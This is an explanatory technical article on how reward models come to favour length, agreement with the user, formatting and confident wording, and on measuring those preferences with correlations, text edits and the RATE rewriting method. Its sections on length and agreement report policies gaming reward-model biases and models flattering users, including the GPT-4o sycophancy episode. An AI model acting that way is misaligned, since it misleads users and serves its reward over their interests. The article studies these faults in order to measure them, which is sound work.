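# Measuring how reward models respond to length, sycophancy, formatting and hedging: activation steering compared with text edits

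## Reward models, concept directions and spurious preferences

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, a score that should be higher for better responses. AI developers use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training in which a second language model, the policy, learns to write responses that score well. The scores can also depend on features that have little to do with quality. Researchers have found reward models that favour long answers, agreement with the user, bulleted lists or confident wording, and a policy trained on such scores can learn to write responses with these features. There are two main ways to measure such a preference. One is to edit the text of a response and compare the scores before and after. The other, activation steering, is to change the reward model's activations,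 the numbers it computes as it processes the text, while keeping the text the same.

### From comparisons to scores

Reward models learn from comparisons. An annotator or a prompted language model sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026). Choosing between two answers is often easier than scoring each one, and the results are often more reliable (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). But these judgments are often hurried. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, and Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who evaluate them quickly.

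To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model then gives the probability that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points gives about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to give the responses that annotators chose a high predicted probability of winning. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one and grows as the chosen response falls further behind.

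The formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding five points to every response's score changes no prediction, so a single score means nothing by itself, and scores on different prompts can't be compared directly. The size of a point also varies from model to model. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which presents a software library for looking inside reward models, reports the average score gap between the better and the worse response on several kinds of prompt. The gaps ran from 4.5 to 9.4 points in one open model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.02 to 0.10 in another, ArmoRM. A half-point penalty would be small compared with the Skywork gaps but much larger than any of the ArmoRM gaps.

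The score itself comes from a small addition to an ordinary language model. Such a model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each one, its hidden state. Normally a last layer converts the hidden state into a prediction of the next token. A reward model has a reward head there instead, a vector of weights w and a constant b:

r = w·h + b

Here h is the final hidden state at the last token of the response, and w·h means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The model processes text from left to right, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole response. *CRISP* (2026) describes a typical construction on top of two small language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The head starts from random weights, and training adjusts both the head and the entire language model beneath it.

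Some developers prompt an ordinary language model, with no reward head, to grade responses in words. This is known as LLM-as-a-judge. Lambert reprints the judge prompt for the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which lists helpfulness, accuracy and depth as criteria and includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict. According to Lambert, such judges tend to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-modelling benchmarks. Both are graders, a general term for anything that scores responses for training or evaluation. Text edits work on either kind, but steering needs access to the model's internals, which rules out any grader that a company offers only through an online interface.

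### How scores shape a policy

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. This repeats with new responses at each step. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 64 prompts with eight responses each per step, and ran its starting policies for 600 steps. Even a slight preference in the reward model's scores can therefore affect the policy many times.

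Lambert mentions that models pushed too far in this process can end up repeating text, switching languages or writing mathematical reasoning that is easy to follow but extremely wrong. Most implementations therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares the two models by taking the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the frozen copy, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over responses the policy now writes. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and large when the policy often writes text that the frozen copy would hardly ever produce.

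A coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits how far training can raise the reward. The best trade-off for a given β has an exact formula, and forecasts of training rely on it. Because the optimiser weighs the penalty against the raw scores, doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes from this that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still train different policies. Predicting a reward model's effect in training therefore requires knowing how far apart it scores two answers, as well as which one it prefers.

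Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model's scores without training the policy. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The selected responses can still differ greatly from the policy's average output. Suppose a policy hedges in half of its answers and the reward model always scores hedged answers below unhedged ones. With N = 4, a hedged answer is selected only if all four candidates are hedged, which happens one time in sixteen.

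A similar problem appeared in a commercial product on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and validated their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI wrote that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery down (quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*). The case shows a reward signal affecting the public through the policy trained on it, although the diagnosis is the company's own, made after the fact and without a controlled experiment.

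### Concept directions

In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each token carries a vector that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a particular layer and token is an activation. *VIAS* (2026) explains that the residual stream is a natural place to intervene because the model computes its output from the representation held there, so an edit changes what the model does. In the Skywork model that Nadaf studied, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Apart from a rescaling step at the end, the final hidden state h, which the reward head reads, is the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers have added to it.

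Researchers often look for concepts in this space as directions. The idea behind this, the linear representation hypothesis, is that a model encodes a concept such as formality or doubt along a straight line, so that moving an activation one way along the line amounts to more of the concept and moving it the other way to less. Finding the line takes texts that differ in the concept and in as little else as possible. For hedging, meaning explicit expressions of uncertainty, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used pairs built on one template. With an answer filled in, a pair looks like this:

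- "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Canberra."
- "The answer is Canberra."

They ran the hedged and plain versions of many such answers through a reward model and recorded the activation at the last token of each. The concept direction v is the average activation of the hedged texts minus the average activation of the plain ones. Content that both versions share, such as Canberra or the question about Australia, largely cancels in the subtraction, leaving whatever distinguishes the hedged texts as a group.

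The hedged sentence is also seven words longer than the plain one, and only the hedged one uses "I", so the direction may partly reflect length and first person as well as uncertainty. *VIAS* warns that different concepts can also produce similar vectors. Researchers usually check for this with cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are perpendicular. Researchers can also choose where to take the averages. They commonly compute candidate vectors at several layers and token positions and then choose among them, sometimes by picking whichever has the strongest effect, as *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports.

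Once a researcher has a direction v, they can add a multiple of it, α·v, to the model's activations and run the rest of the computation as usual. This changes the text a generative model produces or the score a reward model outputs.

### When is a preference spurious?

A preference is spurious when an attribute changes the score without making the response better for the purpose at hand. *Reward Bias Substitution* formalizes this for a set of texts whose true quality is assumed to be known. A feature is spurious on that set if the expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all other features are fixed. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the resulting reward as a weighted sum of a response's real acceptability and a feature that the preference data reward although it has no intrinsic tie to acceptability. A small example in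 that paper shows how training on this combined reward can lower the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive on the data.

Both accounts assume a true quality, which comparisons alone do not establish. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many different reward functions fit the same preference data. A spurious feature can therefore be indistinguishable from one that matters. Someone has to specify how the score should respond to each attribute, which takes some care because each is sometimes desirable.

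A longer answer may simply contain more information. When *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared detailed, ordinary and concise responses, the detailed ones won most often and the concise ones least, in line with how much information they carried. LLM judges decided the winners, so the result shows that judges reward information, but not how much information a reader would want. Fein and colleagues avoid this problem by using school mathematics problems, where one can stretch a correct solution from about 171 words to 477 and keep it correct. They accept that length may have some effect on the score, but hold that wordiness alone should not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer.

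Whether a response should agree with the user depends on whether the user is right. A reward model that marked down all agreement would penalize correct answers too, so Fein and colleagues score agreement with correct and incorrect suggestions separately. They also keep only the questions that the reward model gets right when the user suggests nothing, because they consider deferring to the user defensible when the model would have been wrong anyway. Formatting has no answer key, and a numbered list may well help someone follow a recipe but get in the way in a condolence letter. Wang and colleagues treat formatting as having no value for a careful reader, while Lambert argues that style is tied to what a text conveys and that people are right to care about it.

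Hedging is the hardest of the four to judge because its value depends on whether the answer is right. It differs from vagueness, which is a lack of specific claims. For example, "I'm not entirely sure, but I think it was 1847" is hedged but specific. For tasks that the reward model can judge, Fein and colleagues propose that a direct correct answer should score at least as high as a hedged correct one, followed by a hedged wrong answer and then a direct wrong answer. Adding the same hedging phrase should therefore slightly lower the score of a correct answer and slightly raise the score of a wrong one.

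Evidence from people gives this ranking some support. In an experiment described in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change on the correct ones. When the hedges were placed according to the AI's own uncertainty, the differences were no longer significant, so the benefit appears to depend on hedging the turns that are wrong. How much doubt an answer should express also depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses a scheme that gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong one, so declining to answer is the better choice whenever confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. Declining goes further than hedging,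 but the same principle applies to both.

*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports tests in which language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and their unhedged answers 40.2%. Hedging is therefore a real but weak sign of error, and a reward model that penalizes it becomes slightly more accurate on average over such answers. However, about three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. The fault to look for is a penalty that lowers the score for "I'm not entirely sure" regardless of whether the answer after it is right.

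### Two measurements and one question

Before training a policy on a reward model's scores, a developer wants to know whether the model gives a response a lower score for including "I'm not entirely sure", and how much lower.

The developer could edit the text, scoring the hedged answer about Canberra before and after deleting the hedge, and repeat this over many answers. Wang and colleagues call the average drop in score when one deletes a feature and keeps everything else its counterfactual price. If the reward model penalises hedging, the counterfactual price is negative, because deleting the hedge raises the score. Or the developer could steer, leaving "The answer is Canberra" unchanged, adding the hedging direction to the activations at increasing strengths, and plotting the score against the steering strength. The slope of that line is the change in reward per unit of steering strength.

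The two numbers can differ. Deleting the hedge also shortens the answer by seven words, and adding a large multiple of v may produce activations that no actual sentence would produce. A policy can earn reward only through text, and as training continues, it writes text unlike the fixed set of responses used for both measurements, which *Reward Bias Substitution* calls the audit distribution. The developer needs to know whether a policy trained on this reward model will stop writing "I'm not entirely sure", and which of the two numbers better predicts this.

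## Correlations between reward and length, agreement, formatting and hedging

The easiest way to look for a preference is to take a set of unedited responses, measure some feature of each, such as its word count, and check whether responses with more of it score higher. The usual summary is a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. Much of the early evidence about reward models, from 2023 and 2024, consisted of such correlations, and the best-known case was length.

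### Length

By 2023 researchers had often noticed that RLHF made answers longer, and most attributed this to the optimiser. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length from the preference data through the reward model to the trained policy. They used three public datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes determined which of two answers to a technical question was preferred. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies in a dialogue and was told to make one unhelpful. The researchers trained a reward model on each dataset, and then a policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

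| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred response is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Accuracy of the reward model on evaluation pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of length and reward among eight responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

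Longer responses are only slightly favoured in the preference data, but the reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses in each pair during training. For most pairs, the gap stayed near zero. When the gap was large, the model had usually scored the longer response higher, whether or not it was the preferred response in the data. The model may therefore have learned to rely on length from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

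For the last row of the table, they sorted responses into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so almost all of the gain came from a shift towards longer responses. The within-bin share of the gain is higher on Stack, perhaps because the answers there were already close to the length limit before training.

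Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when a response has the target length L. On WebGPT, language models acting as annotators preferred the resulting policy to the starting one 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The corresponding figures were 59% and 58% on Stack, and 64% and 63% on RLCD. Length alone does not explain these preferences, although the annotators may favour long answers. Picking the longest of eight samples gave longer WebGPT answers than the length-trained policy (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty rules out repetitive padding, so the policy has to write more descriptively to produce longer responses. If so, rewarding only length also changes other features of the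 text.

Balancing the data by length helped on only some datasets. Removing pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often cut the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### When longer answers are also better

None of these correlations proves that a reward model rewards length itself. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, and ignores length completely. It scores 100 short and 100 long answers from a policy that tends to write more when it knows more:

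| | Correct | Wrong | Average score of correct answers | Average score of wrong answers | Average score overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 40 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Long answers | 80 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Length and score have a correlation of 0.41 here. If we draw a long and a short answer at random and their scores differ, the long one scores higher six times out of seven, a higher rate than in any of the three datasets above. Yet padding a short answer would not raise its score. This is an example of confounding, in which a third quantity, here correctness, is associated with both length and score and makes them look directly connected.

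Confounding can also hide a preference. If the same grader took 0.2 points off every long answer, long answers would still average 0.6 and short ones 0.4, so its scores would correlate positively with length even though it penalises length.

The remedy is to compare answers that are alike in everything but length. In the table, long and short answers score the same among the correct answers, and also among the wrong ones. But this comparison requires knowing which answers are correct and how they differ in anything else that might affect the score. The bins that Singhal and colleagues used do not solve the problem, because an answer of 230 tokens may well say more than one of 100, and their method attributes the whole difference in score to length. They acknowledge that length may be a proxy for informativeness.

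Hedging has the same problem in the opposite direction, because hedged answers are wrong more often. At the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, a grader that rewards only correctness would give hedged answers an average reward of 0.36 and unhedged ones 0.60. The correlation between hedging and reward would be negative, making the grader look biased against phrases like "I'm not entirely sure".

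### Agreement with the user

One can try to account for many features at once with a regression. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a model of the human annotators' choices:

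P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more, and 0 if neither does. The weight α measures how much the feature matters when the other 22 are equal. The formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward model's scores. It predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

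No single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, for example from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points in a Bradley-Terry score. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though whether it ranked first depended on the set-up. Truthfulness also raised the probability. The regression accounts only for the listed features and cannot reliably separate those that overlap. Sharma and colleagues had separate features for beliefs the user states and beliefs the user implies, but the two effects were so hard to separate that they reported only the combined effect.

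They also tested the preference model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, comparing replies that agreed with the user's mistake with replies that corrected it. The agreeing reply scored higher than a brief correction 95% of the time. However, the brief corrections gave no explanation, while each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 samples according to another preference model. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore reflects the agreeing replies' detail and polish, but these explain the 45% less well.

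In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 open models at different stages of training. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had gone through later training. That later training includes imitation of example answers as well as preference optimisation, so the finding does not isolate the effect of reward models. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

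Studies also differ in what they count as agreement. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and notes that current research does not check whether people perceive the responses as sycophantic. A correlation found with one measure may not hold for another.

### Formatting and stated confidence

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended the search to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*, counting features in the preferred and rejected responses of four datasets. In votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, preferred responses averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 for the AlpacaEval benchmark, the averages were 325 and 239. Both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer responses with bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone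 ("Sure, here are …"), and GPT-4's preference was usually stronger. These preferences were weaker in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated helpfulness, truthfulness and other qualities separately.

How often a feature appears in preferred and rejected responses is a poor guide to what a reward model will learn. Zhang and colleagues removed one feature at a time from 200 responses and had several graders compare the versions. One reward model, FsfairX, was trained on data in which 15.4% of preferred and 15.9% of rejected responses contained exclamation marks. Despite this small difference, it chose the version with the exclamation mark in only 28.5% of pairs. Zephyr, a chat model trained directly on UltraFeedback comparisons, chose it in 72% of pairs, although exclamation marks in that dataset were slightly less common in preferred responses (22.5%) than in rejected ones (24.0%).

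Correlations are especially likely to miss a preference for a rare feature. Bold text appears in fewer than 2% of the responses in these datasets, so even a strong preference for it hardly affects a correlation computed over all of them. Zhang and colleagues showed that a few biased pairs can change a reward model's preferences. They first removed every response containing a list or bold text from the training data, and the resulting reward model chose the version with a list 51% of the time. Adding pairs in which the list always won raised this to 71.5% at a rate of about one pair in 700, and to 77.5% at one in 140. Because the researchers controlled the data, this is evidence that the added pairs caused the increase. The reward model trained without any bold text still chose bold 57.5% of the time, so a feature can affect the score even when it is missing from the comparisons.

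Stated confidence is also hard to study through correlations, because preference datasets seldom contain responses that rate their own confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) therefore appended a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to responses from RewardBench, a test set for reward models. All the reward models they tested tended to score a response higher with a rating of 7 to 10 than with one of 0 to 3, whether annotators had chosen or rejected the response. The effect was weaker when the prompt did not ask for a rating. This text edit leaves the answer before the rating unchanged, so it avoids the confounding that affects hedged answers.

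Leng and colleagues also found that language models' confidence ratings were spread over the scale before preference training but bunched near the top afterwards. This comparison can't show which part of the training was responsible, so they fine-tuned a reward model to favour high ratings on good responses and low ratings on bad ones, then used it to train a new policy. On school mathematics problems, the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.44 percentage points smaller than with ordinary PPO, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Policies trained on the same prompts with the original reward model were less well calibrated, which suggests that the reward model is one cause of the high confidence ratings.

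More recent reward models vary more. Fein and colleagues appended "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and checked whether each reward model gave more reward to higher confidence on the questions it could answer itself. The correlation was 0.35 for the best of five models, Skywork-Llama-8B, and almost zero for the oldest, a DeBERTa model from 2023.

### The writing style of particular models

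Fein and colleagues also looked for a feature that no reader would think to count: how much a response resembles the output of one particular language model. For each of ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, they computed

Δsₘ = log Pₘ(y | x) / bytes(y) − the median of the same quantity over the other nine models

Pₘ(y | x) is the probability that model m assigns to response y after prompt x. Dividing by the size of the text in bytes keeps length alone from making a response look improbable, and subtracting the median removes the effect of how ordinary the text is for language models in general. Δsₘ is positive when the response is more typical of model m than of the others. The correlation between Δsₘ and reward is a rank correlation over 4,800 responses to 2,400 prompts from real users.

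The average size of the correlation was about 0.1 for each of the five reward models, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reward ranks. For individual language models, it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had the highest correlation with every reward model, from 0.18 to 0.37. Responses that more closely resembled Llama-2-7B's tended to get lower scores from Skywork-Llama-8B (−0.21) and higher scores from the DeBERTa model (0.16).

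The two reward models built on Llama 3.1 both correlated more strongly with the Qwen model (0.25 and 0.27) than with Llama 3.1 itself (0.19 and 0.11), which gives little support to the idea that reward models favour text from related models. Fein and colleagues suggest that the reward models picked up familiar styles from their training data, in which these model families are common. Confounding could also explain the correlations, because text typical of Qwen2.5-7B may be better on average and the calculation does not control for quality.

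### Correlation across prompts and within a prompt

The style correlations have another weakness, which comes from pooling responses to thousands of different prompts. Scores on different prompts aren't directly comparable, so a pooled correlation can depend on differences that mean nothing. Suppose a grader scores three answers to each of two prompts:

| Prompt | Lengths in words | Scores |
|---|---|---|
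| What is the capital of Australia? | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
| How does a bill become law? | 200, 300, 400 | 8, 7, 6 |

Within each prompt, longer answers score lower, and the correlation between length and score is −1. Across all six answers the correlation is 0.79, because the second prompt has both longer answers and higher scores. Subtracting five points from every score for the second prompt would not change how answers to the same prompt compare, but it would lower the correlation across all six answers to −0.30.

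The two effects separate exactly if one works with covariance, which is the correlation before one divides by the spread of each quantity:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance of the prompt averages

In the example this is 313 = −37 + 350. Adding the same constant to all the scores for a prompt changes only the last term and makes no difference to training. Lamparth and colleagues note that this shift leaves the best policy under a KL penalty the same but can change a regression of the reward on features of the text. Best-of-N sampling also compares only responses to the same prompt. The within-prompt term is therefore the relevant one for a policy, and forecasts of training use it.

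Singhal and colleagues found within-prompt correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. Fein and colleagues report much smaller ones for newer reward models. Across 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts, their five models had within-prompt correlations between −0.06 and 0.17. Part of the drop may come from the different prompts and policy, since even the 2023 DeBERTa model reached only 0.17. For the same kind of data, the correlations averaged 0.32 in absolute value when pooled over all prompts, compared with 0.10 within prompts. One model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, had a pooled correlation of 0.37 on the benchmark RewardBench 2 and a within-prompt correlation of −0.06 on the general prompts.

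Correcting the pooled correlation instead of the within-prompt one can do harm. Fein and colleagues tested a published method that estimates the overall relation between length and reward and removes it. On the general prompts, the method cut the average pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.04, but the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.10 to 0.12. On school mathematics problems, the within-prompt figure rose from 0.08 to 0.10, and the reward models picked a correct answer out of 64 61.2% of the time, down from 62.1%.

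Comparing answers to the same prompt does not remove confounding, however. Even if all 200 answers in the earlier table responded to a single question, length would still correlate with the score of a grader that ignores it. Lamparth and colleagues define a reward model's reliance on a feature by fitting the score to all the listed features at once, much as Sharma and colleagues did with human choices. They stress that the resulting weights depend on the reward model, the list of features and the set of texts, so the same reward model can get different weights on texts that a trained policy writes.

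## How counterfactual text edits measure what a grader rewards

A counterfactual edit avoids the confounding that affects correlations by comparing two versions of the same answer. If the versions differ only in a hedge, the hedge must cause any difference in score. In practice, almost every edit also changes something else, and much of the work is identifying those other changes and correcting for them.

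### The effect of an attribute

Let W be 1 when a response has the attribute, say a hedge, and 0 when it doesn't. In principle each response has two versions, Y(1) with the hedge and Y(0) without it, alike in everything else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, define a grader's sensitivity to the attribute as the average treatment effect, or ATE:

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

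Here R is the grader's score, X is the prompt, and E is the average over the prompts and responses in the test set. The data contain only one version of each response, so someone has to write the other.

The same difference can be averaged over only some of the responses. The average treatment effect on the treated (ATT) is how much reward responses with the attribute would lose, on average, without it. The average treatment effect on the untreated (ATU) is how much responses without the attribute would gain, on average, from having it. The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group. Wang and colleagues' counterfactual price is an ATT, because you can delete a feature only from responses that contain it. Adding a hedge to plain answers gives an ATU.

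The ATT and ATU can even have opposite signs. Suppose a hedge costs a correct answer half a point and gains a wrong answer half a point. At the error rates in *Wrong with Confidence*, 64% for hedged answers and 40% for unhedged ones:

- ATT = 0.64 × 0.5 − 0.36 × 0.5 = +0.14
- ATU = 0.40 × 0.5 − 0.60 × 0.5 = −0.10

If one answer in five contains a hedge, the average treatment effect is about −0.05. A researcher who deletes hedges would conclude that this grader rewards them, while one who inserts hedges would conclude the opposite. Reporting results for correct and wrong answers separately removes the disagreement.

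### Ways of making the pair

| Edit | What stays the same | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the feature by rule | Every other character | Grammar, flow and a little length |
| Add a fixed phrase | The whole original answer | Length, and whether the text still makes sense |
| Have a language model rewrite the answer | Whatever the model leaves alone | Wording, typos, tone, length and facts |

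Wang and colleagues use rules to find headers, bold text and list markers. One of their sample responses has four bold phrases and two list items, and either kind of formatting can be deleted without changing the other. This works only for features they can locate in the text, so they could not measure how much the grader rewards length.

Researchers can also use word lists to test the effect of hedging. *Style over Substance?* (2026) used confident and cautious rewrites of 504 scientific papers, but these differed both in hedges and in boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim. The researchers therefore used dictionaries to add hedges to the confident versions while keeping the boosters. All three language models acting as reviewers then gave lower scores, which is stronger evidence that hedges lower scores than the full rewrites could provide.

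Adding a fixed phrase to an answer leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but the phrase may not fit the answer. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added the same apology, fake source or closing offer of help to answers that LLM judges then compared for safety. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because some judges favour an answer for its position. In one example, the apology reads "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this", and the tweets the user requested follow directly. The contradiction between refusing and complying may affect a judge's verdict as well as the apology itself.

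Even a neutral phrase can affect the score. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, a reward model scored the answer "Rome" higher than "It is Rome" for a question about Italy's capital. The drop in score after adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" could likewise come partly from the delay before the answer. To check, one could add an equally long phrase that expresses no doubt, such as "In reply to the question you asked".

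No simple rule can edit flattery or tone, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite the response, changing only that trait. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) keeps only the pairs of original and rewritten responses that pass automatic checks. One of its instructions is to remove redundancy while keeping the claims, sentiment and numbers. A program can detect a missing number fairly easily, but a slight change of tone is harder to catch.

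Reward models can be very sensitive to wording, so small changes matter. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that minor changes to the input, chosen to preserve its meaning or the correct ranking, sometimes pushed the accuracy of leading reward models well below chance. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) distinguishes the benchmark's template edits, which guarantee the same meaning, from noisier ones such as converting text to speech and back. A language model's rewrite is closer to the noisier kind, so the change in score reflects both the attribute and everything else the rewriter altered.

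### Why RATE rewrites twice

The procedure that Reber and colleagues propose, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), corrects for these other changes by having the language model rewrite its own rewrite. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, the obvious estimate of its effect uses one rewrite:

R(y) − R(Re(y, 0))

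This compares an original with a rewriter's output, so it includes any general improvement or damage from rewriting. RATE restores the attribute with a second rewrite and compares the two rewritten versions:

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For a response without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, and RATE subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's. RATE does not use the original's score in either case. Averaging the differences within each group gives the ATT and ATU.

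Reber and colleagues illustrate this with film reviews and an attribute that should not matter, whether the review starts with a vowel. They added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, such as one that begins "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". When told to change only the opening, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, and they stayed fixed when it restored the opening.

| Original review | Score of original | Score of rewrite | Score of second rewrite | Effect of vowel, one rewrite | Effect of vowel, two rewrites |
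|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0 | −0.1 |

With only one rewrite, starting the first review with a vowel seems to lower its score by two points, but the typos cause that drop. In the second review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" and then to "My ex-girlfriend". The accidental change to "ex-girlfriend" is in both rewrites, so its effect also largely cancels when the two are compared.

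The general argument needs two assumptions. Split a response into the attribute W, the features Z that the rewriter never touches, and the features ξ that it may alter, such as typos. The first assumption is that ξ has the same distribution after a rewrite in either direction. The second is that the reward is a sum of two parts:

R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ)

Both parts may also depend on the prompt. For a response that has the attribute, RATE then computes

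[A(1, Z) + B(ξ₂)] − [A(0, Z) + B(ξ₁)]

where ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the altered features after the first and second rewrites. On average B(ξ₂) equals B(ξ₁), which leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z), the effect of the attribute alone. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, with bounded rewards and independently sampled data, the estimates are correct on average and their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses. They present the assumptions as sufficient conditions under which the method works, without claiming that they hold in general.

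There is some reason to doubt the first assumption. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) had language models paraphrase texts 15 times in a row and found that the versions came to alternate between two clusters of similar wording. These models were only paraphrasing, so rewrites that change an attribute may behave differently. But if second rewrites score d points higher than first ones for reasons unrelated to the attribute, RATE overstates the effect by d for responses that had the attribute and understates it by d for those that lacked it. These errors cancel in the ATE if the two groups are equally large, but they remain in the ATT and ATU.

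The second assumption fails if a feature changes the score more in some texts than in others. When Wang and colleagues deleted headers and bold text, their reward model's score fell by an average of 0.174 standard deviations. It fell by 0.028 when they deleted only list markers, and by 0.485 when they deleted all three. List markers therefore raised the score by 0.028 with headers and bold text present and by 0.311 without them. The 0.311 may be too high, because the researchers also joined the list items into a paragraph when they deleted all the formatting. Still, if a rewriter adds headers and bold text to everything it writes, RATE would estimate a much smaller effect for lists than they have in plain answers.

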